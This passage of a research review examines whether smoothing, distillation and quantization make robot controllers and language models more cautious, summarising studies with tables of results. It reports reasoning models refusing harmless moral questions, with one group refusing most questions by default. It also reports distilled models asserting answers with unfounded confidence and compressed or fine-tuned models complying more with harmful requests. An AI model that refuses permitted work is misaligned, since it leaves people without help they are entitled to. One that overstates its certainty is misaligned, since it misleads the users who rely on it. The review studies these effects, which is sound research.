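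In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot hand to turn a cube and rescaled the weights in the network's last layer to limit its sensitivity to its inputs. The smoothness score improved from 1.82 to 0.09, but the hand moved smoothly because it had hardly learned the task, and its return fell from 5,025 to 166.

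But a limit on sensitivity doesn't have to produce timid behaviour. *TACO* (2025) describes a controller for acrobatic drone flight that limits the sensitivity of every layer. If a network has five layers and each can amplify a change by at most 1.5, the whole network can still amplify it by up to $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, before any scaling of its inputs and outputs.

### When smoothing costs return

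The effect of smoothing on return varies widely between experiments, even for the same method. When Mysore and colleagues used PPO to train agents to land a simulated spacecraft, CAPS reduced the return from 169 to 141. In Christmann and colleagues' version of the task, CAPS reduced it from 170 to −117. Combining CAPS with LipsNet gave −304, while L2C2 alone raised the return to 192. Christmann and colleagues suggest that some agents got stuck optimising smoothness before they had learned to land.

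If that is right, a penalty that starts at zero and grows during training should do less damage. Ahn, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) with a method called CATS. It drops CAPS's spatial penalty and keeps the temporal one, raising its weight steadily from zero. The table shows their results with PPO.

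| Task | Return: unpenalised | Return: LipsNet++ | Return: CATS | Score: unpenalised | Score: LipsNet++ | Score: CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,411 | 2,297 | 2,973 | 1.464 | 0.266 | 0.127 |
| Hopper | 2,658 | 1,878 | 3,002 | 1.162 | 0.543 | 0.222 |
| Lunar Lander | 221 | 135 | 227 | 0.209 | 0.144 | 0.194 |
| Pendulum | −218 | −671 | −184 | 0.469 | 0.553 | 0.343 |
| Walker | 3,510 | 2,344 | 4,071 | 1.682 | 0.993 | 0.407 |

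With PPO, LipsNet++ gave smoother control on Lunar Lander but a much lower return. On Pendulum it was worse on both measures, so its low return there came from poor learning rather than smoothness. With SAC, it lost little or no return on any of the five tasks. Ahn and colleagues gave both methods the same tuning budget, but LipsNet++ is a rival to their own method and may have needed different settings for PPO.

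A fairer test compared the temporal penalty, the spatial penalty and LipsNet++ at equal levels of smoothness on Hopper and Walker. At moderate levels, all three earned similar returns. Under strong smoothing, the temporal penalty kept substantially more return, probably because it compares only consecutive states, whereas a spatial penalty discourages different actions in any two similar states, even when the best actions differ.

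Researchers had assumed that a temporal penalty alone would leave a policy sensitive to sensor noise. Ahn and colleagues proved a partial link. Let $L_T$ be the average squared difference between an action and the next one. Let $L_S$ be the average squared difference between the actions in two states, drawn independently, that lead to the same next state. Then

$$L_S \leq 2L_T.$$

To see why, fix a next state $s'$ with action $\mu(s')$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average action in the states that lead to it. The average squared distance from those states' actions to $\mu(s')$ is their variance plus $(\bar\mu - \mu(s'))^2$, and the variance is half their average squared difference from one another. Averaging over next states gives

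$$L_T = \tfrac{1}{2}L_S + \mathbb{E}\left[(\bar\mu - \mu(s'))^2\right].$$

The last term can't be negative, which gives the bound. For example, if two equally likely states with actions 0 and 1 both lead to a state with action 0.5, then $L_T$ is 0.25 and $L_S$ is 0.5, which equals the bound.

The bound applies to states that share a successor, and these need not be similar. Ahn and colleagues also claim that the bound makes the policy less sensitive to noise, which assumes that similar states tend to share a successor. Their experiments mostly support the claim. In the noisiest Hopper test with PPO, CATS kept 58% of its return and the unpenalised network kept 51%. CATS also started from a higher return, so a low starting point can't explain its smaller loss.

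Increasing the penalty gradually also mattered. On Ant with SAC, the unpenalised agent scored 3,656 and CATS scored 4,251. Applying CATS's final weight from the start gave only 2,572, although that agent was also smoother. An agent can apparently adapt its movements to the penalty once it has learned the task, but it may never find the rewarding movements if the full penalty applies from the start.

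On a real robot arm, smoothness improved performance. Ahn and colleagues tested whether the arm could hold its hand within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. In simulation, all the methods succeeded every time. On the real arm, the unpenalised network succeeded on 8% of 36 targets, CAPS on 50% and CATS on 72%, because the unpenalised arm shook too much to stay near the target.

### Smooth actions can be large

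Most of these studies report return and smoothness but not the size of the actions. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, measured all three for an improved version of L2C2. In several of their simulations, the actions became both smoother and larger. This is possible because, in a slow, regular oscillation, the change from one step to the next is roughly proportional to the amplitude times the frequency. Halving the frequency and increasing the amplitude by half therefore makes each change about 25% smaller.

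One of the simulated robots was a swimmer with 15 segments. Its motion had many fast components without the penalty but was mostly low-frequency with it, which suggests that the joints had learned to work together. A low smoothness score therefore doesn't guarantee low force, which is what matters to a person in the robot's way.

Action size also depends on how the entropy bonus is computed, a training detail unrelated to smoothness. Many algorithms add this bonus, a reward for acting randomly, so that the agent keeps exploring. The policy picks a number $u$ from a bell curve, and a squashing function converts it into a permitted action. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a bonus computed before the squashing with one computed after it.

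Before the squashing, the agent can always collect more of the bonus by widening the curve, and moving its centre changes nothing. After the squashing, a wide or off-centre curve piles actions up against the limits, which makes them less random. If $H(a)$ is the randomness of the final action and $\mu$ is the centre of the curve, then

$$\frac{\partial H(a)}{\partial \mu} = -2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh u].$$

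The bonus therefore pulls positive centres down and negative ones up, away from the limits.

On a simulated walking task with 80 muscles, three policies with the same network architecture differed in how often their commands were near a limit. When training computed the bonus before the squashing, 71.4% of commands were near a limit and the average return was 13,829. With no bonus, the figures were 29.8% and 16,011, and with the bonus computed after the squashing, they were 18.8% and 15,539. The policy with the fewest commands near a limit therefore did not have the highest return. The share of commands near a limit shows how close a policy is to on-off control, but a command near a limit does not always produce force, because zero is also a limit for a muscle command.

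The muscle policies also depended on the randomness they had trained with. Engineers often remove this randomness after training by having the policy always choose the centre of its action distribution. Doing this to the first policy cut its return from 13,829 to 899 and nearly destroyed its gait, even though removing noise may seem cautious.

### Falls, collisions and emergency manoeuvres

Most of this work was meant mainly to protect hardware and make simulated controllers usable on real robots, and the published measurements reflect those goals. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier sensitivity limits for humanoids aimed mainly to reduce oscillation.

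| Robot trials | Figures reported | Evidence on falls or disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, Mysore and colleagues | Tracking error, current, smoothness | All ten agents could fly |
| Quadruped, Christmann and colleagues | Return, smoothness | Response to being lifted or flipped, on video |
| Humanoids, Chen and colleagues | Jitter, joint speed | Recovery from pushes, on video |
| Arm, Ahn and colleagues | Success rate, smoothness | Success rate only |
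| Quadruped, Kobayashi and Yamanaka | Tracking error, torque, work, landing impact | Response to sudden commands, on video |

The last of these trials comes closest to a safety test. With ordinary commands, Kobayashi and Yamanaka's penalised robot used less torque than the unpenalised one and landed more softly, while following its commands about equally well. When the researchers then removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the unpenalised robot fell over while the penalised one kept walking. This comparison between similarly competent robots is promising, but it is a demonstration without a count of falls over repeated trials.

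Christmann and colleagues saw a different kind of caution when they lifted their quadruped or turned it over. The unpenalised networks produced bursts of violent movement, while a network that combined LipsNet with L2C2 stopped moving until someone set it upright. Stopping is the right response when a person is holding the robot, but not on a staircase or in a road.

Smoothness can also delay an emergency response. If a smooth controller took one second to build up to the emergency braking described earlier, the car's stopping distance from 60 km/h would grow from about 28 metres to about 36. A machine that has to balance will fall if the penalty weakens its corrections below the minimum gain needed to stay upright.

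A penalty's form affects how much it interferes with emergency actions. CATS averages squared changes over all steps, so a full-strength change of 1 once in a thousand steps adds only as much to the penalty as constant jitter of about 0.03. This would barely discourage rare emergency braking, if training included emergencies in which braking earned a reward. The penalty in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies to changes in the rate of change, so it allows a steady increase in braking but still discourages a sudden start.

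Kobayashi and Yamanaka's method instead concentrates on the worst cases. It uses an exponential formula to combine the penalties in each batch of training data, so a penalty five times the average gets about $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of an average one. This is useful when the largest changes are errors caused by noise, but an emergency stop is also a large change. Their robot coped with sudden sideways commands, although those commands told it what to do. If an obstacle suddenly appeared, the controller would have to recognise the danger and choose a response.

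## Distilled robot controllers and language models

Distillation, unlike a smoothness penalty, is usually applied after a policy has finished learning from its rewards. The student is usually trained only to match this teacher policy, so its objective includes no penalty for a crash or a harmful answer. If the student can't copy the teacher exactly, its training doesn't particularly favor safer mistakes, and it may not be as cautious as the teacher.

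### Small copies of game-playing agents

Distillation has a good record of preserving skill. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) trained student networks to copy agents that played Atari video games. It recorded a teacher's input screens and the value the teacher assigned to each possible move, converted the values into probabilities, and trained the student to match them by minimizing KL divergence. Students with much smaller networks played at expert level, and a single student trained on several games outperformed the single-game teachers. *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun and Fazli, 2019) trained teacher and student at the same time. In most games, it could shrink the student to as little as 1.7% of the teacher's size without losing performance.

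A policy can therefore need much less capacity than the network that first learned it. But a game score doesn't measure whether the student takes fewer risks. Shrinking controllers is also less common than one might expect from this history. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) notes that networks in deep reinforcement learning are typically small already, so distillation mostly transfers skill to a network with a different design or training settings.

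### Copies that are steadier than the original

Distillation can also make a policy less sensitive to small changes in what it observes. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to a weakness in how the teachers learn. Many agents use temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value of each state towards the reward plus the agent's own estimate for the next state. A value function can be split into components, some smooth and some jagged. A smooth component hardly changes from one state to the next, while a jagged one flips between high and low. In a simplified model with a separate entry for each state, the error in each component shrinks as

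$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)},$$

where $t$ is training time and $\lambda$ is close to 1 for smooth components and can be as low as $-1$ for jagged ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error in the most jagged component shrinks at a rate of 1.99, about 200 times faster than the error in a constant one. The network therefore has to fit jagged detail early in training, and Lyle and colleagues argue that this teaches it to memorise states separately. A fresh student sees only the teacher's final outputs, which already contain the smooth structure.

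Lyle and colleagues tested the students by adding random noise to Atari screens and checking whether an agent still chose the same move. They also blended pairs of screens and checked whether the agent's move matched its move for either original. Distilled networks were more consistent than their teachers on both tests. The most consistent students learned only from the teacher's chosen moves, and they matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of four games. In another set of games, each teacher practised on ten levels, and distillation clearly improved play on new levels in five of the games. Lyle and colleagues attribute the gains to stable training targets, so the results are not evidence in favour of smaller networks. An agent can also be perfectly consistent without being cautious, like the car that always goes.

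Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound on how much a distilled policy can lose in new situations. They average the outputs of $N$ students and compare the result's return, $J$, with the best possible return, $J^*$:

$$J^* - J \;\leq\; \frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)\bigr)}\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

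The three $L$ terms measure how sharply the reward, the next state and the student's action respond to small changes, and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the training situations cover the new ones. Both $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the networks and the data, and $C_2$ also depends on the chosen probability with which the bound holds.

The theorem gives only limited support for smooth policies. A less sensitive student has a smaller $L_\pi$ and therefore a tighter bound, but the theorem requires $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)$ to be below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_T = 1$, $L_\pi$ must be below about 0.01, so the policy has to do almost the same thing everywhere. The balancing robot described earlier, whose tilt doubles at each step, has $L_T = 2$ and can't meet the condition with any policy. The guarantee therefore mainly applies to systems in which disturbances die out by themselves. It also assumes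 infinitely wide networks and a teacher that is optimal in training.

The practical advice worked better than these conditions might suggest. A simulated robot arm learned to reach a target with its shoulder in four positions, and Weltevrede and colleagues tested it with the shoulder elsewhere. One student network scored 0.78, ten scored 0.86 and a hundred scored 0.98, compared with 1.17 in the training positions. But a single student trained on eight positions scored 1.11, so better coverage helped more than a hundredfold increase in the number of networks. Adding networks also makes a policy more complex, at least by parameter count.

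### Averaging two safe actions

The theorem assumes a teacher that always does the same thing in the same situation. When the teacher varies, an obvious way of copying it can be dangerous. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and the teacher steers left ($-1$) or right ($+1$) with equal probability. A student that outputs one steering angle $a$ and trains on squared error has an expected loss of

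$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2 + \tfrac12(a+1)^2 = a^2 + 1.$$

The loss is smallest at $a = 0$, so a student that minimizes it drives straight into the obstacle, and more training data won't change that.

A student trained perfectly on squared error outputs the teacher's average action, $\bar a$, in each situation. The average squared size of the teacher's actions is $\bar a^2$ plus their variance, so the student's squared actions are never larger on average than the teacher's, and they are smaller wherever the teacher's actions vary. The student would look more conservative by that measure, even though the smallest action available in the example causes the crash.

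The student can still hit the obstacle when the teacher favors one side. If the teacher goes left 70% of the time, the student steers left by 0.4, which is too little if clearing the obstacle takes 0.5.

The usual remedy is to let the student represent several choices. It can divide the steering range into segments and give each one a probability, as the Atari students did with moves. It will then go left half the time and right half the time. A single bell curve is not flexible enough to do this. The curve that best fits the teacher's actions has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 38% of random draws fall between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and hit the obstacle. If the engineer removes the randomness by always using the centre of the curve, every attempt hits the obstacle.

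A teacher with a fixed rule can cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose it always goes left when the obstacle is slightly to the right, and right when it is slightly to the left. A student whose steering can change by at most 10 units per metre of sideways position needs 20 centimetres to change from one choice to the other. In the middle 10 centimetres, it steers too little to miss the obstacle. A low-sensitivity policy can therefore be worst where the teacher must choose firmly between left and right, and a smoothness penalty can cause the same failure.

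### Teachers that know more than their students

A teacher can also act boldly for reasons that the student can't observe. Imagine a walking robot that trains in a simulator where one floor in ten is icy. The teacher receives the exact friction as privileged information, and it walks at 1.5 metres per second on dry floors and 0.5 on ice. The student has no friction reading. Under squared error, it learns the average speed,

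$$0.9 \times 1.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.4,$$

and crosses ice at nearly three times the teacher's speed.

Learning from rewards could give a very different result. Suppose the robot's reward for each walk equals its speed, unless it goes faster than 0.5 on ice, in which case it falls and receives $-c$. Always walking at 1.5 gives an average reward of $1.35 - 0.1c$, and always walking at 0.5 gives 0.5. A robot that can't detect ice should therefore slow down everywhere if $c$ is greater than 8.5. The copied policy walks at 1.4 even if $c$ is 1,000, because $c$ is not part of its training. Researchers call this loss of performance the imitation gap. It would remain even if the student had an enormous network, because the student still couldn't detect ice.

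There are several remedies:

- **Memory.** A student that remembers recent sensor readings can sometimes infer what the teacher knows. In 2020 Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a four-legged robot this way, with a student that relied on a history of readings from its own body. A robot that feels a foot slip can slow down, though it has to step on the ice first.
- **Rewards.** Training can combine imitation with the original reward. In 2021 Weihs and colleagues proposed adjusting the balance from state to state, so that the student relies on rewards where it can't reproduce the teacher's choices.
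- **A less informed teacher.** Engineers can hide the extra information from the teacher for part of its training, or penalise it for behaviour that the student can't copy. The teacher then has a reason to walk carefully on any floor that might be icy.

### Refusal after training on harmless examples

Researchers most often measure caution in language models by whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether distillation preserves these refusals. The researchers distilled three chat models into smaller ones from the same family: Llama from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion, Gemma from 9 billion to 2 billion, and Qwen from 7 billion to 3 billion. The smaller models already refused most harmful requests before distillation.

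The training data contained 11,435 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss measured the student's error against those answers, and the other half measured its KL divergence from the teacher. One version of the data used each model's chat format, with the special markers that separate a user's message from the reply, and the other used the same text without the markers. After training, all the students received harmful requests in the normal chat format, and automated judges assessed whether each reply complied.

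| Student and test | Complied before | After, trained with chat format | After, trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

All three students became more compliant after training in the chat format. The rates also rose on two other tests but stayed at or below 11%.

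Leaving out the chat format made the effect much smaller in most cases. The main exception was Llama, which complied with 29.8% of HarmBench requests, but this result may be specific to one training objective. When Budathoki and colleagues reversed the direction of the KL divergence, Llama trained without the chat format complied with 12.6% of the requests, close to its original rate, compared with 26.6% when trained with the chat format.

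The students trained without the markers may have kept their caution only because they learned less. Gemma's score for following ordinary instructions rose from 22.4 to 23.6 without the chat format and to 30.2 with it. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because one Llama student scored lower on instructions than another but complied with more harmful requests. That comparison, however, depends on the unusual 29.8% result.

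They also measured each model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Training without the chat format left this direction almost unchanged, with a similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Training with the format lowered the similarity to between 0.53 and 0.75. This suggests that the chat format affects how the models represent harmful requests, though a student that had learned very little would also keep its original direction.

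The protection was weaker when harmful requests came without chat markers. On SORRY-Bench, students trained without the markers then complied at rates 13 to 21 percentage points higher than the original models did. Gemma's rate rose from 19.9% to 41.0%. Training without the chat format seems to have protected refusals mainly when requests use that format.

Budathoki and colleagues found that Gemma complied with 16.9% of SORRY-Bench requests when only the teacher used the chat format, 18.3% when only the student did, and 51.4% when both did. This suggests that the combination caused the damage, although they describe the student's format as the main cause.

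Ordinary fine-tuning on the same chat examples, without a teacher, also made the models refuse less. On SORRY-Bench, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 16.0% to 53.2% for the 2-billion Gemma and from 12.1% to 46.4% for the 9-billion Gemma. The loss of refusals therefore required neither a teacher nor a student as small as the 2-billion model. The likely cause is the data, in which harmless requests always receive an answer and the model gets no practice at refusing. Any loss of refusals from quantization would need a different explanation, because quantization changes a model's weights without showing it new examples.

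### Copying a cautious teacher's refusals

Training a model on data without refusals may make it refuse less. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (February 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether copying refusals from a careful model helps. They trained three student models on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages. The test used 3,150 other requests, some in languages absent from training. The teacher, o1-mini, gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of them.

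All three students gave harmful answers more often than before. The rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 5.7% to 8.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also rose from 12.5% to 13.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but that change was not statistically significant across repeated runs. Students with 13, 12 and 14 billion parameters also got worse, by 8.4, 6.8 and 0.9 percentage points respectively.

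The content of the refusals may explain part of the result. Another model classed 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which discussed a sensitive topic carefully or gave some safe information. A student trained on boundary cases can learn to engage with the topic without learning where the teacher stops. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues removed these cases, the damage was smaller, and two models gave fewer harmful answers than they had before distillation. This is one of the clearer results in which distillation increased caution, but the training examples had to be simplified first.

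The students also lost general ability. Their accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the loss persisted after the researchers removed the boundary cases. Some of the decline in safety may therefore come from narrow training that damaged the models more broadly.

### Reasoning models that refuse the wrong questions

Distillation can make a model more cautious in some ways and less cautious in others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) compares ways of turning a chat model into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Some models learned from written examples of reasoning, some through reinforcement learning, and some by distillation from a stronger reasoning model. The table gives average rates for each group.

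| Behaviour | Chat models | Reasoning examples | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Refused questions about events after training | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |
| Toxicity with a neutral prompt | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers with a neutral prompt | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |

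The distilled models refused nearly a third of harmless moral questions, such as whether an everyday action was wrong. Yet they attempted most questions about events after their training data ended, where it is usually better to admit ignorance. On a test of harmful requests, Kini and colleagues reported safety scores of 80% for the chat models and 20% for the distilled ones. An average refusal rate over all these questions would hide most of the problem, because the excess refusals on some would offset the missing refusals on others.

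Distillation did help with privacy. Kini and colleagues gave the models personal details, such as addresses and card numbers, and counted how often they disclosed them. Under prompts that pressed for disclosure, the rate fell from 96.5% in the chat models to 49.7% in the distilled ones. Under prompts that encouraged protection, it fell from 22.4% to 5.1%. For simple direct requests, it fell only from 86.3% to 81.5%. The distilled models refused more often in all three settings, so garbled replies don't fully explain the improvement. Distillation also kept toxicity closer to the original level than the other two methods did.

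The models trained on reasoning examples refused 74% of questions about 2023, which their training data covered, and answered almost none correctly. Kini and colleagues compare this to a policy of refusing by default. These models look the most careful if judged only by their refusals, but they lost the ability to tell which questions they should answer. Similarly, the small model described earlier learned from stock refusals to stop using its tools.

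The distilled models did not all start from the chat models used as their baselines, which weakens the comparison. DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model from a mathematics model that had not gone through the same chat training. Some of the missing refusals may therefore have been absent before distillation.

### Certainty without the evidence

The imitation gap has a counterpart in language models, where the information hidden from the student is often the correct answer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each word of it. The teacher can be the same model with the solution added to its prompt, in which case the student has as many parameters as its teacher. Zhang, Peng and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Certainty* (April 2026) that this method teaches the student to be as certain as its teacher without having the teacher's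 evidence.

They prove three propositions. Let $X$ be the question, $Z$ the teacher's extra information, $\mu_T(X,Z)$ the teacher's chance of answering correctly, and $\mu(X)$ the student's.

1. **The student can't reproduce the teacher's confidence exactly.** If $Z$ helps to predict whether an answer is right, no rule based on $X$ alone can equal $\mu_T(X,Z)$. The best guess under squared error is the average over $Z$, and it leaves an unavoidable error equal to the variance of $\mu_T$ for a given question. The walking robot had the same problem with speed.
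2. **The teacher's answers vary less.** If $Z$ says something about the right solution, the teacher's choices have lower entropy, or randomness, than they would without it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues argue that copying them makes the student's choices artificially sharp.
3. **The confidence target is too high.** Designers choose $Z$ because it helps, so on average $\mu_T(X,Z)$ exceeds $\mu(X)$.

The third point explains why averaging the teacher's confidence doesn't produce a figure that matches the student's accuracy. Suppose a student answers one kind of question correctly 60% of the time. If the teacher only learned whether the student's answer was right, its confidence would be 100% in 60% of cases and 0% in the rest, so the average would match the student's accuracy. But the teacher always receives the correct solution, so it is always confident, and the average is close to 100%.

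The sharpening in the second point depends on the objective. On-policy distillation typically minimises reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$. Suppose the hidden information points to answer A in 70% of cases and to B in 30%, and the teacher gives 99% to whichever answer it supports. The student can't tell the cases apart. Its average reverse KL is smallest when its probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's, so that

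$$\frac{q(A)}{q(B)} = \left(\frac{0.99}{0.01}\right)^{0.7-0.3} \approx 6.3.$$

The student therefore chooses A about 86% of the time, although the evidence supports A in only 70% of cases. If the teacher is 99.9% confident, the student chooses A 94% of the time. With KL in the other direction, the student would stay close to 70%. If the hidden information were evenly split between A and B, the student would choose A 50% of the time with KL in either direction, so a teacher's confidence alone doesn't make the student overconfident.

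Zhang, Peng and colleagues asked models to state their confidence before and after one such method.

| Model and task | Correct, before and after | Stated confidence, before and after | Excess confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science questions | 31.0%, 49.1% | 89.7%, 97.2% | 58.7, 48.1 points |
| Qwen, tool use | 64.7%, 67.6% | 97.1%, 99.6% | 32.4, 32.0 points |
| Olmo, science questions | 33.8%, 45.2% | 83.1%, 88.2% | 49.3, 43.0 points |
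| Olmo, tool use | 54.4%, 67.6% | 91.1%, 98.1% | 36.7, 30.5 points |

Stated confidence rose in all four cases, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them shrank. Zhang, Peng and colleagues nevertheless describe the rise in confidence as worsening overconfidence. The stronger evidence of harm is that confidence sometimes became less informative. On tool use, Qwen gave nearly every answer the same high rating, so the chance that a correct answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%. For Olmo, that chance rose from 35% to 50% on the same task.

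After ordinary distillation, confidence stayed close to 100% in Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Small students were about as confident as large ones, even though they were wrong more often.

The proposed remedy has the student attempt each question several times during training, then replaces the confidence in the training text with the share of attempts that succeeded. Qwen's stated confidence on tool use then averaged 69.9%, almost equal to its accuracy of 70.6%. On science questions it became underconfident, with a confidence of 38.2% and an accuracy of 50.0%. In both cases accuracy was slightly higher than after ordinary distillation, so the added caution did not come from weaker learning.

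Students can also act as though they had the teacher's information. In *DAPD*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted cases in which a model asserted an answer without support and then built its reasoning around it. Averaged over five model sizes, these cases rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 outputs as distillation continued, while the average score on competition mathematics fell from 59.6 to 53.2. The behaviour remained rare, so it may not account for the whole drop in score.

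Earlier remedies filter the teacher's guidance or give less weight to the parts that seem to depend on hidden information. Wu and colleagues instead gave the teacher and student comparable information during training. The teacher still saw the reference solution, and the student's predictions were conditioned on its own complete answer. Late in training, this reduced unsupported claims by 45% and raised the average mathematics score by 6.2 points compared with ordinary distillation.

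A student can become too certain even when its teacher has no extra information. A language model can answer the same question in many ways, but standard distillation often trains the student on one sampled answer. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distilled GPT-2, an early language model, into a smaller version on biomedical questions, and its answers were noticeably less varied than the teacher's. A teacher that divides its answers between two diagnoses may thus produce a student that always gives the same one.

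Other experiments by Cui and Pei had different results. When they trained 20 students from the same starting weights on the same teacher answers, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. Small classifiers also kept nearly all of their teachers' uncertainty on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, although they learned only from the teacher's top choice. Across many similar images, a teacher's top choices can still show which digits are easy to confuse. When language models were trained on five answers per question instead of one, with a method that combined the answers, the students' similarity to the correct answers rose from 0.32 to 0.37, and their variation from answer to answer followed the teacher's more closely.

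## Quantized and pruned language models

When engineers quantize or prune a model after training, they usually don't retrain it to adjust to the change, so such models provide a test of whether compression by itself makes a model more cautious.

The most direct evidence comes from a November 2026 experiment on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each, reported in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026). Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them, but kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry.

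### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya rounded each weight to one of 16 values (4 bits) and gave the original model and the 4-bit copy the same prompts. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the request asked. In one setting, each model was given a harmful request and a short compliant opening to the reply, to test whether it would continue. In the other, each model wrote the whole reply itself, to 400 adversarially worded requests.

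An 8-bit copy of each model showed how much the results vary when a model barely changes. The 8-bit copies predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals, but when the reply had already begun, the judge's verdict changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts for the three models. The changes mostly cancelled out, and no model's compliance rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. Because a changed verdict on one request is weak evidence of an effect, Kaya compared overall rates.

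The table gives the difference between each 4-bit copy and its original, in percentage points.

| Model | Compliance, reply already begun | Compliance, model's own opening | Refusal of plainly worded harmless requests | Refusal of harmless requests in an adversarial style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

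Two of the planned tests showed a clear shift. Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 18.0% to 24.2% when the opening of its reply was already written, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 45.0% to 34.8% when it wrote its own opening. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting. Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand, without seeing which copy had produced them. By those labels, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose by 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33.

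Llama's apparent caution extended to harmless requests written in the same adversarial style. The 4-bit copy refused 15.2% of them, compared with 9.5% before quantization. The odds of refusing these requests rose by a factor of about 1.7 and the odds of not complying with harmful ones by a factor of about 1.5, so the copy had become no better at distinguishing the two. Kaya had not planned the comparison on harmless requests in advance, so it is less reliable than the main result.

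General damage to the models doesn't explain the shifts either. Of the three models, Llama lost the least ability to predict ordinary text under 4-bit rounding, yet it had the largest shift. In all three, another 4-bit format, MXFP4, damaged prediction more than any other format, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's compliance almost unchanged when the reply had already begun.

### Errors of equal size

A 4-bit copy of a model has weights $W + E$, where $W$ is the original weights and $E$ is the small rounding error added to each one. To test whether any error of that size would have had the same effect, Kaya built nine other copies. One reversed every error, giving $W - E$. Three shuffled the errors among neighbouring weights, and three replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. The last two halved or doubled the real error.

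| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, own opening |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, average of three | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| Random noise, average of three | +0.2 | +2.5 |

Over all six shuffled and random copies, the shift averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, and both intervals include zero. Reversing the error reversed the direction of both shifts.

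The reversal is informative because $E$ and $-E$ are exactly the same size. If damage as such made a model more cautious, both would make it more cautious. Let $f(E)$ be the change in compliance that an error $E$ causes. It splits into a part that changes sign with the error and a part that doesn't:

$$f(E) = \frac{f(E)-f(-E)}{2} + \frac{f(E)+f(-E)}{2}.$$

For Llama, the first part is $(-10.3-3.7)/2 = -7.0$ points and the second is $(-10.3+3.7)/2 = -3.3$ points. For Qwen2.5-3B, they are 4.6 and 1.6 points. A general drift would appear in the second part, which is smaller for both models, so most of each shift came from the particular pattern of rounding errors.

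The evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen2.5-3B. On average, Llama's three shuffled copies moved nearly half as far as the real 4-bit copy, and in the same direction. Neither reversed copy differed significantly from its original, but each differed clearly from the 4-bit copy. With so few random copies, a modest general drift in Llama remains possible.

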